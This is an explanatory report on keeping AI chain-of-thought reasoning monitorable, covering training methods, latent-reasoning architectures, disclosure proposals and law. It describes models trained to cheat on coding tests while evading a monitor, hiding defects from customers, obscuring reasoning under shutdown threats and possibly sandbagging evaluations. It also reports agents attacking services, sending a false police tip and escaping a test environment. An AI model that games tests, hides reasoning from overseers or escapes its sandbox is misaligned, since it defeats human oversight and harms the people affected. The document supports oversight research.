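X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought, O is the output, and H is a measure of uncertainty. The first term is how uncertain someone would be about the output after reading only the prompt. The second is how uncertain they would still be after also reading the chain of thought.

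Nobody can calculate this exactly for a language model, so the researchers estimate it from a group of n attempts at the same prompt. The reward for attempt i is:

rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log of the average of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all n attempts]

Here p is the model's own probability for output oᵢ after a particular chain of thought. Suppose that in one of four attempts, the model writes "I'll just return the values the tests expect" and then writes a program that does so. It assigns that program a probability of 0.8 after this reasoning, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the reasoning from the other attempts. The average is 0.25, so the part in brackets is log(0.8 / 0.25) ≈ 1.16. If the reasoning in all four attempts had been only "I'll write a function that meets the specification", the model might assign the program a probability of 0.25 in each case, and the reward would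 be log 1 = 0.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the program is honest. It also levels off for the most informative quarter of attempts, so that training concentrates on the vaguer ones.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from largely the same group, proves that a chain of thought must share some information with the output to be useful to a monitor, but that this isn't enough. The text might reveal which variable names the code will use but not whether the code cheats. It might also carry that information in a form the monitor can't read.

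The new method therefore limits how far the model may change what it does after a given piece of reasoning. The limit uses the χ² divergence, which for new probabilities p and old probabilities q is the sum of (p − q)² / q. Suppose the phrase "handle empty lists first" used to precede cheating code 5% of the time. To turn it into a private signal for cheating, training might have to raise this to 95%, which gives:

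0.9² / 0.05 + 0.9² / 0.95 ≈ 17

The researchers allow a budget of between 0.2 and 1, which such a signal would far exceed if it appeared in every attempt. But the budget applies to the average across attempts, so a signal that appeared in one attempt out of fifty would add only about 0.34 and could fit within most of the budgets they tried.

This method puts direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Anwar and colleagues defend it on the grounds that no monitor takes part in the training and nobody labels any thought as bad. The model therefore gets no feedback about what a particular monitor catches, which it could otherwise use to learn to evade that monitor. The researchers also want the chain of thought to help with kinds of misbehaviour nobody has thought to label. They accept that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.

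### Repairing three kinds of damage

The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning they had first made less informative.

| What degraded the reasoning | Measure | Degraded model | After monitorability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for long reasoning | Judge's score for the reasoning, out of 4 | 3.48 | About 3.66 |
| Reward for evading a monitor | Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
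| | Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Documents about monitoring | Replies that deny a product defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| | Denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The first was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. A language-model judge scored the completeness and clarity of its reasoning on difficult science questions. The length penalty had lowered the score from 3.79 to 3.48, and the new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. These changes in score are small, and a separate comparison in the same paper gives the retrained model 3.465 on the same science questions, which would mean no recovery. The two analyses presumably scored the reasoning differently.

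The second model is the Qwen model that had learned to evade its monitor. Undetected cheating (the share of programs that cheat multiplied by the share of cheating the monitor misses) fell from about 85% of all programs to 17%. The share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, while the false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the χ² limit, the monitor caught more of the cheating (54.5%), but it raised false alarms on 20.1% of the programs that did not cheat, and only 20.7% of all programs were correct.

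To find out what had improved, the researchers gave the retrained model's reasoning to the old, cheating model and had it write the code. The old model got 47.6% of the problems right, almost as many as the retrained model. The new reasoning therefore still had its usual meaning for the old model, which is good evidence that the retrained model had not developed a private code in its reasoning. The result also shows that the training's effect was mostly to make the model reason its way to honest solutions, and only partly to make it admit to cheating.

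Researchers trained the third model, GPT-OSS-120B, on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers, then on documents describing a monitor and a threat to shut the model down. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, but the model's reasoning still became less open. The new training then reversed much of this change.

The method also helped undamaged models. On three safety benchmarks, monitors that read a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning became 3 to 11 percentage points better at predicting whether the model would answer safely. A probe of the model's hidden states improved by 3 to 9 points, although the training did not use a probe.

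The main drawback is longer reasoning. On a set of science questions, the compressed model's median chain of thought grew 35%, from 230 tokens to 311, still less than half of the original 681. The undamaged GPT-OSS-120B wrote 14% more sentences with a tight budget and 62% more with a looser one. A smaller model judging moral questions wrote about twice as much. A company that pays for every token would notice these increases, but they are far smaller than the savings a fully latent design might promise.

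Monitorability training didn't reverse every change. After adjusting for length, the compressed model followed instructions about its reasoning 6.1% of the time, compared with 3.2% before compression, and the training left this rate at 6.0% to 7.0%. The researchers had also chosen in advance how the three damaged models would fail, and nobody has shown that the gains would survive further training or occur in a frontier agent.

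### Smaller models that write more

A developer can also get more readable reasoning by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of 100, used the same kind of reinforcement learning on all of them, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could perform about as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

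The extra compute depends on both model size and answer length, because the compute for an answer is roughly proportional to parameters × tokens. If OpenAI increased parameters and training data in equal proportion, the reported 100-fold range in training compute implies that the largest model had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest (10 × 10 = 100). The smallest could then write ten times as many tokens for the same compute. In a hypothetical case where the large model wrote 500 tokens and the small one needed 8,000 to do as well, the small one would use 16 / 10 = 1.6 times as much compute.

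The developer could instead spend the same extra compute on longer reasoning from the large model, which would give slightly better answers but much less monitorability. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up by choosing the small model. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend. The tests also covered only mathematics, science and programming, which are close to what the models had trained on.

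Training may also take more compute. Karthik, Liza and Mariia argue in *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* that teaching a small model to reason at great length takes far more compute than training a larger model of similar ability, because reinforcement learning scales worse than pretraining. They add that some work, such as recalling facts, gains little from being written out.

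Longer reasoning does seem to help with a frontier model. Most of Astra's decline came from shorter chains of thought, and in several tests the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. The gap remained in tests involving destructive actions and in one set of health questions. In the health questions, a patient's opinion swayed Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent, and more text doesn't help when the explanation is wrong.

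Developers can save compute by asking a model for more text only when something looks suspicious. OpenAI's follow-up questions helped most when the original reasoning was short.

### Limits on hidden steps

None of these measures restricts what a new architecture can do between tokens. The simplest restriction is a cap on how many times a model can loop through its layers between tokens. At present, a cap would sacrifice little performance, since two loops have done best in comparisons that held computation equal. The cap should apply to the total number of layer steps between tokens, because a developer could otherwise loop fewer layers more often. It should also apply during training, which would make it harder to raise the number of loops later.

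A design could instead require readable text after a set amount of hidden computation. For example, an 80-layer model might be allowed ten continuous thoughts before it must write a sentence. The thoughts and the pass that starts the sentence would take 11 × 80 = 880 layer steps, compared with 80,000 for a chain of 1,000 passes.

For the sentence to be a real checkpoint, its text must be all that later tokens receive from the thoughts. Normally, later tokens can also attend to the stored results of the thoughts, and to those of the sentence, which the model calculated while attending to the thoughts. The software would have to delete both sets of results and run the sentence through the model again as plain text. This would take little time, because the model can process the whole sentence in parallel.

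The larger drawback is that the model would forget whatever its sentence leaves out. At 17.6 bits per token, a 20-token sentence carries forward at most 352 bits of what the thoughts had worked out. This loss also makes the checkpoint useful, because a model that left the incriminating part of its reasoning out of the sentence would no longer have that part, and would have to work it out again or hide it in the wording.

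Korbak and colleagues left open whether a hybrid design could keep part of the reasoning visible while the rest stayed latent. One possibility is to train a latent model together with a decoder that turns its thoughts into text. The placeholder experiments showed that text can match the right answer without describing what the model used. A stricter test would decode the thoughts, turn the text back into vectors and let the model continue from those. If its answers were just as good, the text probably contained what the model needed. A developer could run this test on one task in a hundred with little extra computation, but would also have to check that an unrelated model could read the text.

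Karthik and colleagues took the opposite approach to looping by making a model use fewer layers. They added components that let a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters stop partway through a pass when the next token is easy to predict. This is meant to leave less spare computation for hidden planning. At a moderate setting, 47% of tokens stopped early, but this saved only 6.4% of layer steps, and a judge's rating of the text's coherence fell from 8.9 to 7.5 out of 10. When 22.4% of layer steps were saved, the rating fell to 1.1.

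If the text grew by more than 7%, the moderate setting would save no computation. The longest possible hidden chain doesn't shrink, because any token can still use all 28 layers. The researchers had not yet finished the reinforcement learning meant to push more reasoning into the text, and they warn that a model might respond by writing filler.

### Architecture, capability and frontier use

| Measure | Helps against opaque architectures? | Helps against decline from capability? | Most advanced use or test |
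|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards for the content of reasoning | No | Partly, by not teaching concealment | OpenAI's frontier models |
| Monitorability training | Only if the model still writes | Yes, where it leaves things out by habit | Open-weight model, 120 billion parameters |
| Smaller model, longer reasoning | No | Yes | OpenAI's experimental models |
| Cap on loops or depth | Yes | No | GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI |
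| Required readable text | Yes | No | Untested in the form described here |
| Decodable hidden states | Possibly | No | Small models |
| Early stopping | Partly | Possibly | Model with 1.5 billion parameters |

Pachocki and colleagues found that better pretraining alone improves what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, so a cap can't prevent readable reasoning from declining as models become more capable. OpenAI says it is working on training that encourages monitorability without encouraging concealment, but it has not reported using such training on a released model.

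Monitorability training could also give false reassurance if a developer combined it with a latent design. The model could form a plan in its hidden states and write "I'll delete the backup now" just before doing so. A monitor could predict the action almost perfectly from that sentence, so the model would earn a high reward. The monitor could block the action, but the sentence would reveal nothing about the reason for the deletion or the rest of the plan.

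## Disclosure rules, shared commitments and law

A developer that knows how to keep its models' reasoning readable still needs a reason to do so when rivals could save money by giving up readability. Norms, promises and laws can provide one. They mostly affect the third premise of the lock-in argument, that competing developers will take even a small gain.

Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the kind of coordination needed depends on the "monitorability tax", which is the developer's whole cost of staying monitorable compared with what society gains from it. (OpenAI uses the term more narrowly, for what a developer gives up by running a smaller model for longer.) A voluntary agreement might be enough if the tax were a few per cent of computing costs, but it probably wouldn't hold if latent reasoning cut the price of a task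 by two-thirds.

One of the people behind that report became less sure during the project. In a forum post, *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, they still guess that readable reasoning is worth preserving, but think there is a real risk that policy will backfire. For example, companies could meet a rule by training models to write text that looks clear to inspectors.

The table lists the main measures, roughly from weakest to strongest. Open-weight developers are those that let anyone download and modify their models.

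| Measure | Premise it mainly acts on | Does it bind open-weight developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Industry norms | Competition | No |
| Regular disclosure | Competition and difficulty of reversal | Only if they volunteer |
| OpenAI's own limit | Competition | No |
| A standard across laboratories | Competition | Only those that sign |
| Evaluators inside companies | Competition, by exposing broken promises | No |
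| EU rules | Competition and difficulty of reversal | Yes, for the most capable models they offer in the EU |

### What companies would report

In a January 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommended that developers publish evaluations of monitorability, use the scores when they choose data, algorithms and architectures, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", and prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning. The last two recommendations carry the qualifier "all else equal", so they don't apply when a design saves money.

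The Forum cites process supervision as an example of a consideration that could override these norms. Process supervision rewards a model for the individual steps of its reasoning, which may make the model safer but can require training that directly shapes the reasoning text. But the brief doesn't limit exceptions to safety, so a company that looped its model's layers to save 10% could say that it had weighed the norm and found the saving more important.

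Redwood Research published a more demanding proposal on 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release. Each company would regularly report:

- how much reasoning its designs allow without text, for which Redwood suggests opaque serial depth (the longest chain of steps with nothing readable in it);
- its evidence on how monitorable its models are, and how this varies with architecture and training;
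- its policy on designs that allow more latent reasoning, including what evidence would clear such a design and how the company weighs performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only for research. A report in December 2026, for example, would include any such prototype that matched the best public models of June. Redwood wants prototypes included partly because a company can abandon a design more easily early in its development. The proposal is therefore one of the few measures that also address the fourth premise, that going back is difficult.

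A company could still do a lot of work on latent reasoning in models too small to require disclosure. For example, the 1-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained to feed its hidden states forward would not have appeared in such a report. To partly address this, Redwood says companies should also disclose roughly what share of their research computing and staff goes into these designs.

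Outsiders could check a depth figure without seeing the architecture. Redwood thinks interviews with employees could be enough, provided that employees who knew of a false statement could report it to the evaluator. To check the evidence on monitorability, outside experts would see unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets where appropriate.

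In one kind of experiment, a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task while a monitor reads its reasoning. The experimenters first tell the model to avoid detection, then search for better prompts, and finally train it to hide the side task, because it might otherwise deliberately do badly on the test. Redwood suggests reviews about every six months, and possibly whenever a new design makes a model much deeper.

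Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose five indicators, chosen from 21 candidates. They are:

- outsiders' access to the raw chain of thought and to basic facts about the architecture;
- how easily people can follow the text;
- how faithful it is;
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor;
- how much better the monitor does with the text than with actions alone.

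They checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. No company had reported all five, but each of the five had been reported by at least one company, so it is possible to disclose each of them.

The companies' results are hard to compare because most come from private tests. Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, so that companies can use the best methods available and are less able to game the tests. But this also lets a company choose the test that makes its model look best.

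Redwood's measure has loopholes too. A company could lower its reported depth by counting blends of words as readable, but Redwood's requirement that companies publish their method would expose this. Depth also barely reflects the hidden states that agents exchange, so Redwood wants companies to describe separately how agents communicate.

A good monitorability score also doesn't show that anyone is reading the model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running.

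### Does disclosure help rivals, and does it work?

In September, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to news reports that reveal technical advances in frontier models. He argued that publishing methods for training or running such models speeds their spread, so only an extraordinary public interest could justify it. The objection has some merit, because a rival that learned exactly which layers OpenAI loops, and how it keeps training stable, might save months of experiments.

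A depth figure reveals much less, because "twice the depth of Gemma 3" could describe a looped model or an ordinary one with more layers. Redwood accepts that its reports would give away some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest justifies this.

More disclosure might even have discouraged imitation in Astra's case. Rivals already knew about looping from published research, and they learned from the leak that OpenAI had found it worth using. The press mentioned far larger savings than researchers have found in controlled comparisons. If OpenAI's saving was modest, publishing it would have given other companies less reason to follow.

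Davies and Bearman expect disclosure to harm a company's reputation if its models become harder to monitor, and to assure each company that its rivals are also making sacrifices to preserve readable reasoning. The assurance helps only if companies prefer to keep their models' reasoning readable when their rivals do. In the earlier example of four firms, this was true when customers moved to firms with the opaque design. But when each firm gained 1.5 by adopting that design, regardless of what the others did, knowing that rivals had held back would not have changed its choice. Disclosure could then have deterred a firm only if the harm to its reputation outweighed the gain of 1.5.

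OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability and drew heavy criticism, but still released the model. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. But disclosure is the least controversial of these measures. In a 2025 talk, Korbak said that most policy interventions involve complex trade-offs, but that measuring monitorability and using the results in decisions seemed good in almost any case.

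### A limit without a number

OpenAI made a firmer commitment in Astra's system card. It wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations.

The statement doesn't specify the limit, the tests that would measure it, the baseline model, or whether the limit covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. The choice of tests matters. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on each of OpenAI's 13 evaluations, and its successor drops to 0.10 on sabotage but stays the same on the rest. The average falls only to 0.75, so a limit on the average might allow the change. Astra's decline was similarly uneven. The exception is also open-ended, because OpenAI itself would judge whether its new evidence was good enough.

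Others wanted several companies to make a shared commitment. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that it would be a very dark day for AI if a leading laboratory trained a recurrent model, or any other kind that can't be monitored, at frontier scale. Korbak hoped that laboratories would jointly commit to preventing this. Jasmine Wang, also then at OpenAI, called for a "multilab commitment/standard to avoid neuralese". Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to organise an industry-wide standard, and thought this would take careful technical specifications as well as political will.

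Korbak's wording shows why the specifications matter. Astra reportedly loops some of its layers, but Korbak wrote that the dark day hadn't come, so the commitment would have to permit a few loops and forbid many. A cap on depth could do this, although companies would have to decide whether to raise it as ordinary models got deeper. A ban on carrying hidden states from one token to the next would be easier to state and cover the small change that removes the limit on hidden steps. A company could still technically obey a ban on neuralese by training its model to reason in arbitrary symbols, as IBM's researchers did, because those symbols are tokens.

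According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised concerns about the monitorability of its Mythos models. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, but that its reasoning remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". These public disclosures help outsiders follow changes in monitorability, but they don't commit either company to stopping at any particular point.

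Davies and Bearman's audit doesn't cover Chinese developers, and less public evidence is available about them. Zhipu's plans for looped transformers suggest that a standard among American companies alone might not last. But many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so outsiders can calculate their depth without the developer's cooperation. Outsiders can't as easily learn how a developer trained its models or what prototypes the developer has. A commitment by the original developer also wouldn't bind people who modify its models, such as the developer who added loops to Qwen 4.

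### The antitrust problem

A shared standard also carries legal risk, because American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Each company may decide on its own to keep its models' reasoning readable, but if several agree not to use a cheaper design, customers could argue that the agreement kept prices high.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

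Public statements are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, so the lawsuit may fail. But if the companies signed a standard on architecture, nobody would have to prove that an agreement existed. The companies would then have to defend the standard's effects, and a 1978 US Supreme Court ruling limits how they could do so. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competitive bidding, and argued that bidding would lead to unsafe work. The Court ruled against the society, refusing to accept that competition itself was harmful. AI companies might have a better chance if they could show that a standard improved competition, for instance by letting customers compare how monitorable different models are.

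In November, antitrust experts answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators might say, for example, that companies can agree on how to measure depth and publish the results, as long as each makes its own decisions. That would support disclosure but not a shared cap on depth.

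Each company could also make its own public promise. An unconditional promise is legally safer but puts the company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead. A promise to hold back only while rivals do the same begins to look like an offer of a deal. A government could avoid the problem by imposing the standard by law, so that the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

### Evaluators inside the companies

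A promise has little value if nobody can tell when a company breaks it. Suppose a company has promised not to use an opaque design, but would gain 1.5 by secretly adopting one and lose 5 if outsiders found out. It does better to keep its promise only if the chance of discovery is above 30%. At 20%, for example, its expected loss is 1, which is less than the gain.

Evaluators who work inside a company could raise that chance. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access like that of its own employees. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope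 and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Evaluators with access like an employee's might not learn how many times a model runs its layers, since a company can restrict design details to the staff who need them. At OpenAI, whether they learn this depends on the scope agreed with each evaluator. Even if an evaluator learned that a new model was four times as deep as the last, the company could redact the figure from the published report if it considered it confidential. For monitoring architecture, the most useful power would be a guaranteed right to publish a model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

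A company could technically comply by giving evaluators full access to its released models while excluding a prototype with a different design. In November, Davies and Bearman recommended that their audit be repeated by embedded evaluators or an independent verification organisation, with deeper access than public disclosures allow. These arrangements do not require open-weight developers to admit evaluators, but anyone can test published weights, including with the reasoning switched off.

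The policy writer Dean W. Ball wants legislation to make independent technical assessments routine. He compared the public argument over Astra to people arguing about a listed company's finances without audited accounts. Pachocki also wants to go beyond voluntary company frameworks, to "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

### What the EU requires

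The European Union already has rules that apply to both reasoning and architecture. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. A code of practice describes one way to meet those duties, but companies may choose another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls took effect on 2 August 2026, a month before OpenAI released Astra.

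The safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires companies that sign it to give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time they put the model on the market. The report must describe material changes in the risks. Examples include new architectures that materially improve efficiency or capability, and a chain of thought that has become less legible to people. Constantin notes that the code turns what the 2025 position paper asked of developers into a filing with a regulator.

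A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send the information about architecture and legibility on time in an interim report. The AI Office can also request a detailed description of the model's architecture, which the company must keep for at least ten years after release.

The code could also cover a company that raises the number of loops in a model already on the market. Its examples of reasons to update a report include a material change in capabilities through more computation at run time. If such a change undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable, the company has to reassess the risks and update its report before customers get the new version, so it could no longer go from two loops to eight within a day.

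What a disclosure rule reveals depends largely on which changes count as material. A company that began to feed hidden states from one token to the next might call the change immaterial because test scores rose only slightly, although it removes the limit on hidden reasoning. The company could also truthfully report that the model's text was as legible as before, even if much of the reasoning no longer appeared in it.

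The public gets at most a summary with commercial secrets removed, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Companies also don't have to send a report until a model goes on the market, so a prototype kept inside the company may never appear in one. Redwood's proposal goes further on both points, but no company has to follow it.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. A Chinese laboratory that offers such a model in Europe therefore has to meet them. However, a recall by the Commission would have little effect once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

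### American law and the evidence after an accident

In the United States, Congress was considering AI safety legislation in autumn 2026. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An opaque architecture would rarely meet that test, because it makes danger harder to notice but isn't itself an imminent danger. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

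Some states already require developers to report safety incidents. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that these laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that progress in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. They begin with the incidents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a third party's test environment and hacked several companies.

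Legal responsibility often depends on what someone knew or intended. Investigators of the false tip would want to know whether someone had asked for it, whether the agent had misunderstood its task, or whether the agent knew the tip was false. The message to the police would look the same in each case, but the agent's written reasoning might show what had happened, and so whether the user or the developer was at fault.

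A law could instead make developers pay for any harm their agents cause, regardless of intent. This would give them a financial incentive to keep reasoning readable. In the four-firm example, a firm that adopts the opaque design gains 1.5 but lowers the payoff of each of its three rivals by 1.5. If it had to compensate them for the full 4.5, adopting would leave it 3 worse off. But a victim would still have to show which agent caused the harm, and liability alone wouldn't show how to prevent the next incident.

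Rules on keeping evidence would have to change if models reasoned in hidden states. A million tokens of English text take up about 4 megabytes. A million hidden states, each with 8,000 16-bit numbers, take up 16 gigabytes, which is still cheap to store. But only the same model, or one trained for the purpose, can interpret hidden states, so a developer would also have to keep the exact weights, perhaps for years after replacing the model. Even then, investigators with a complete record of an incident might be unable to tell a court why it happened.
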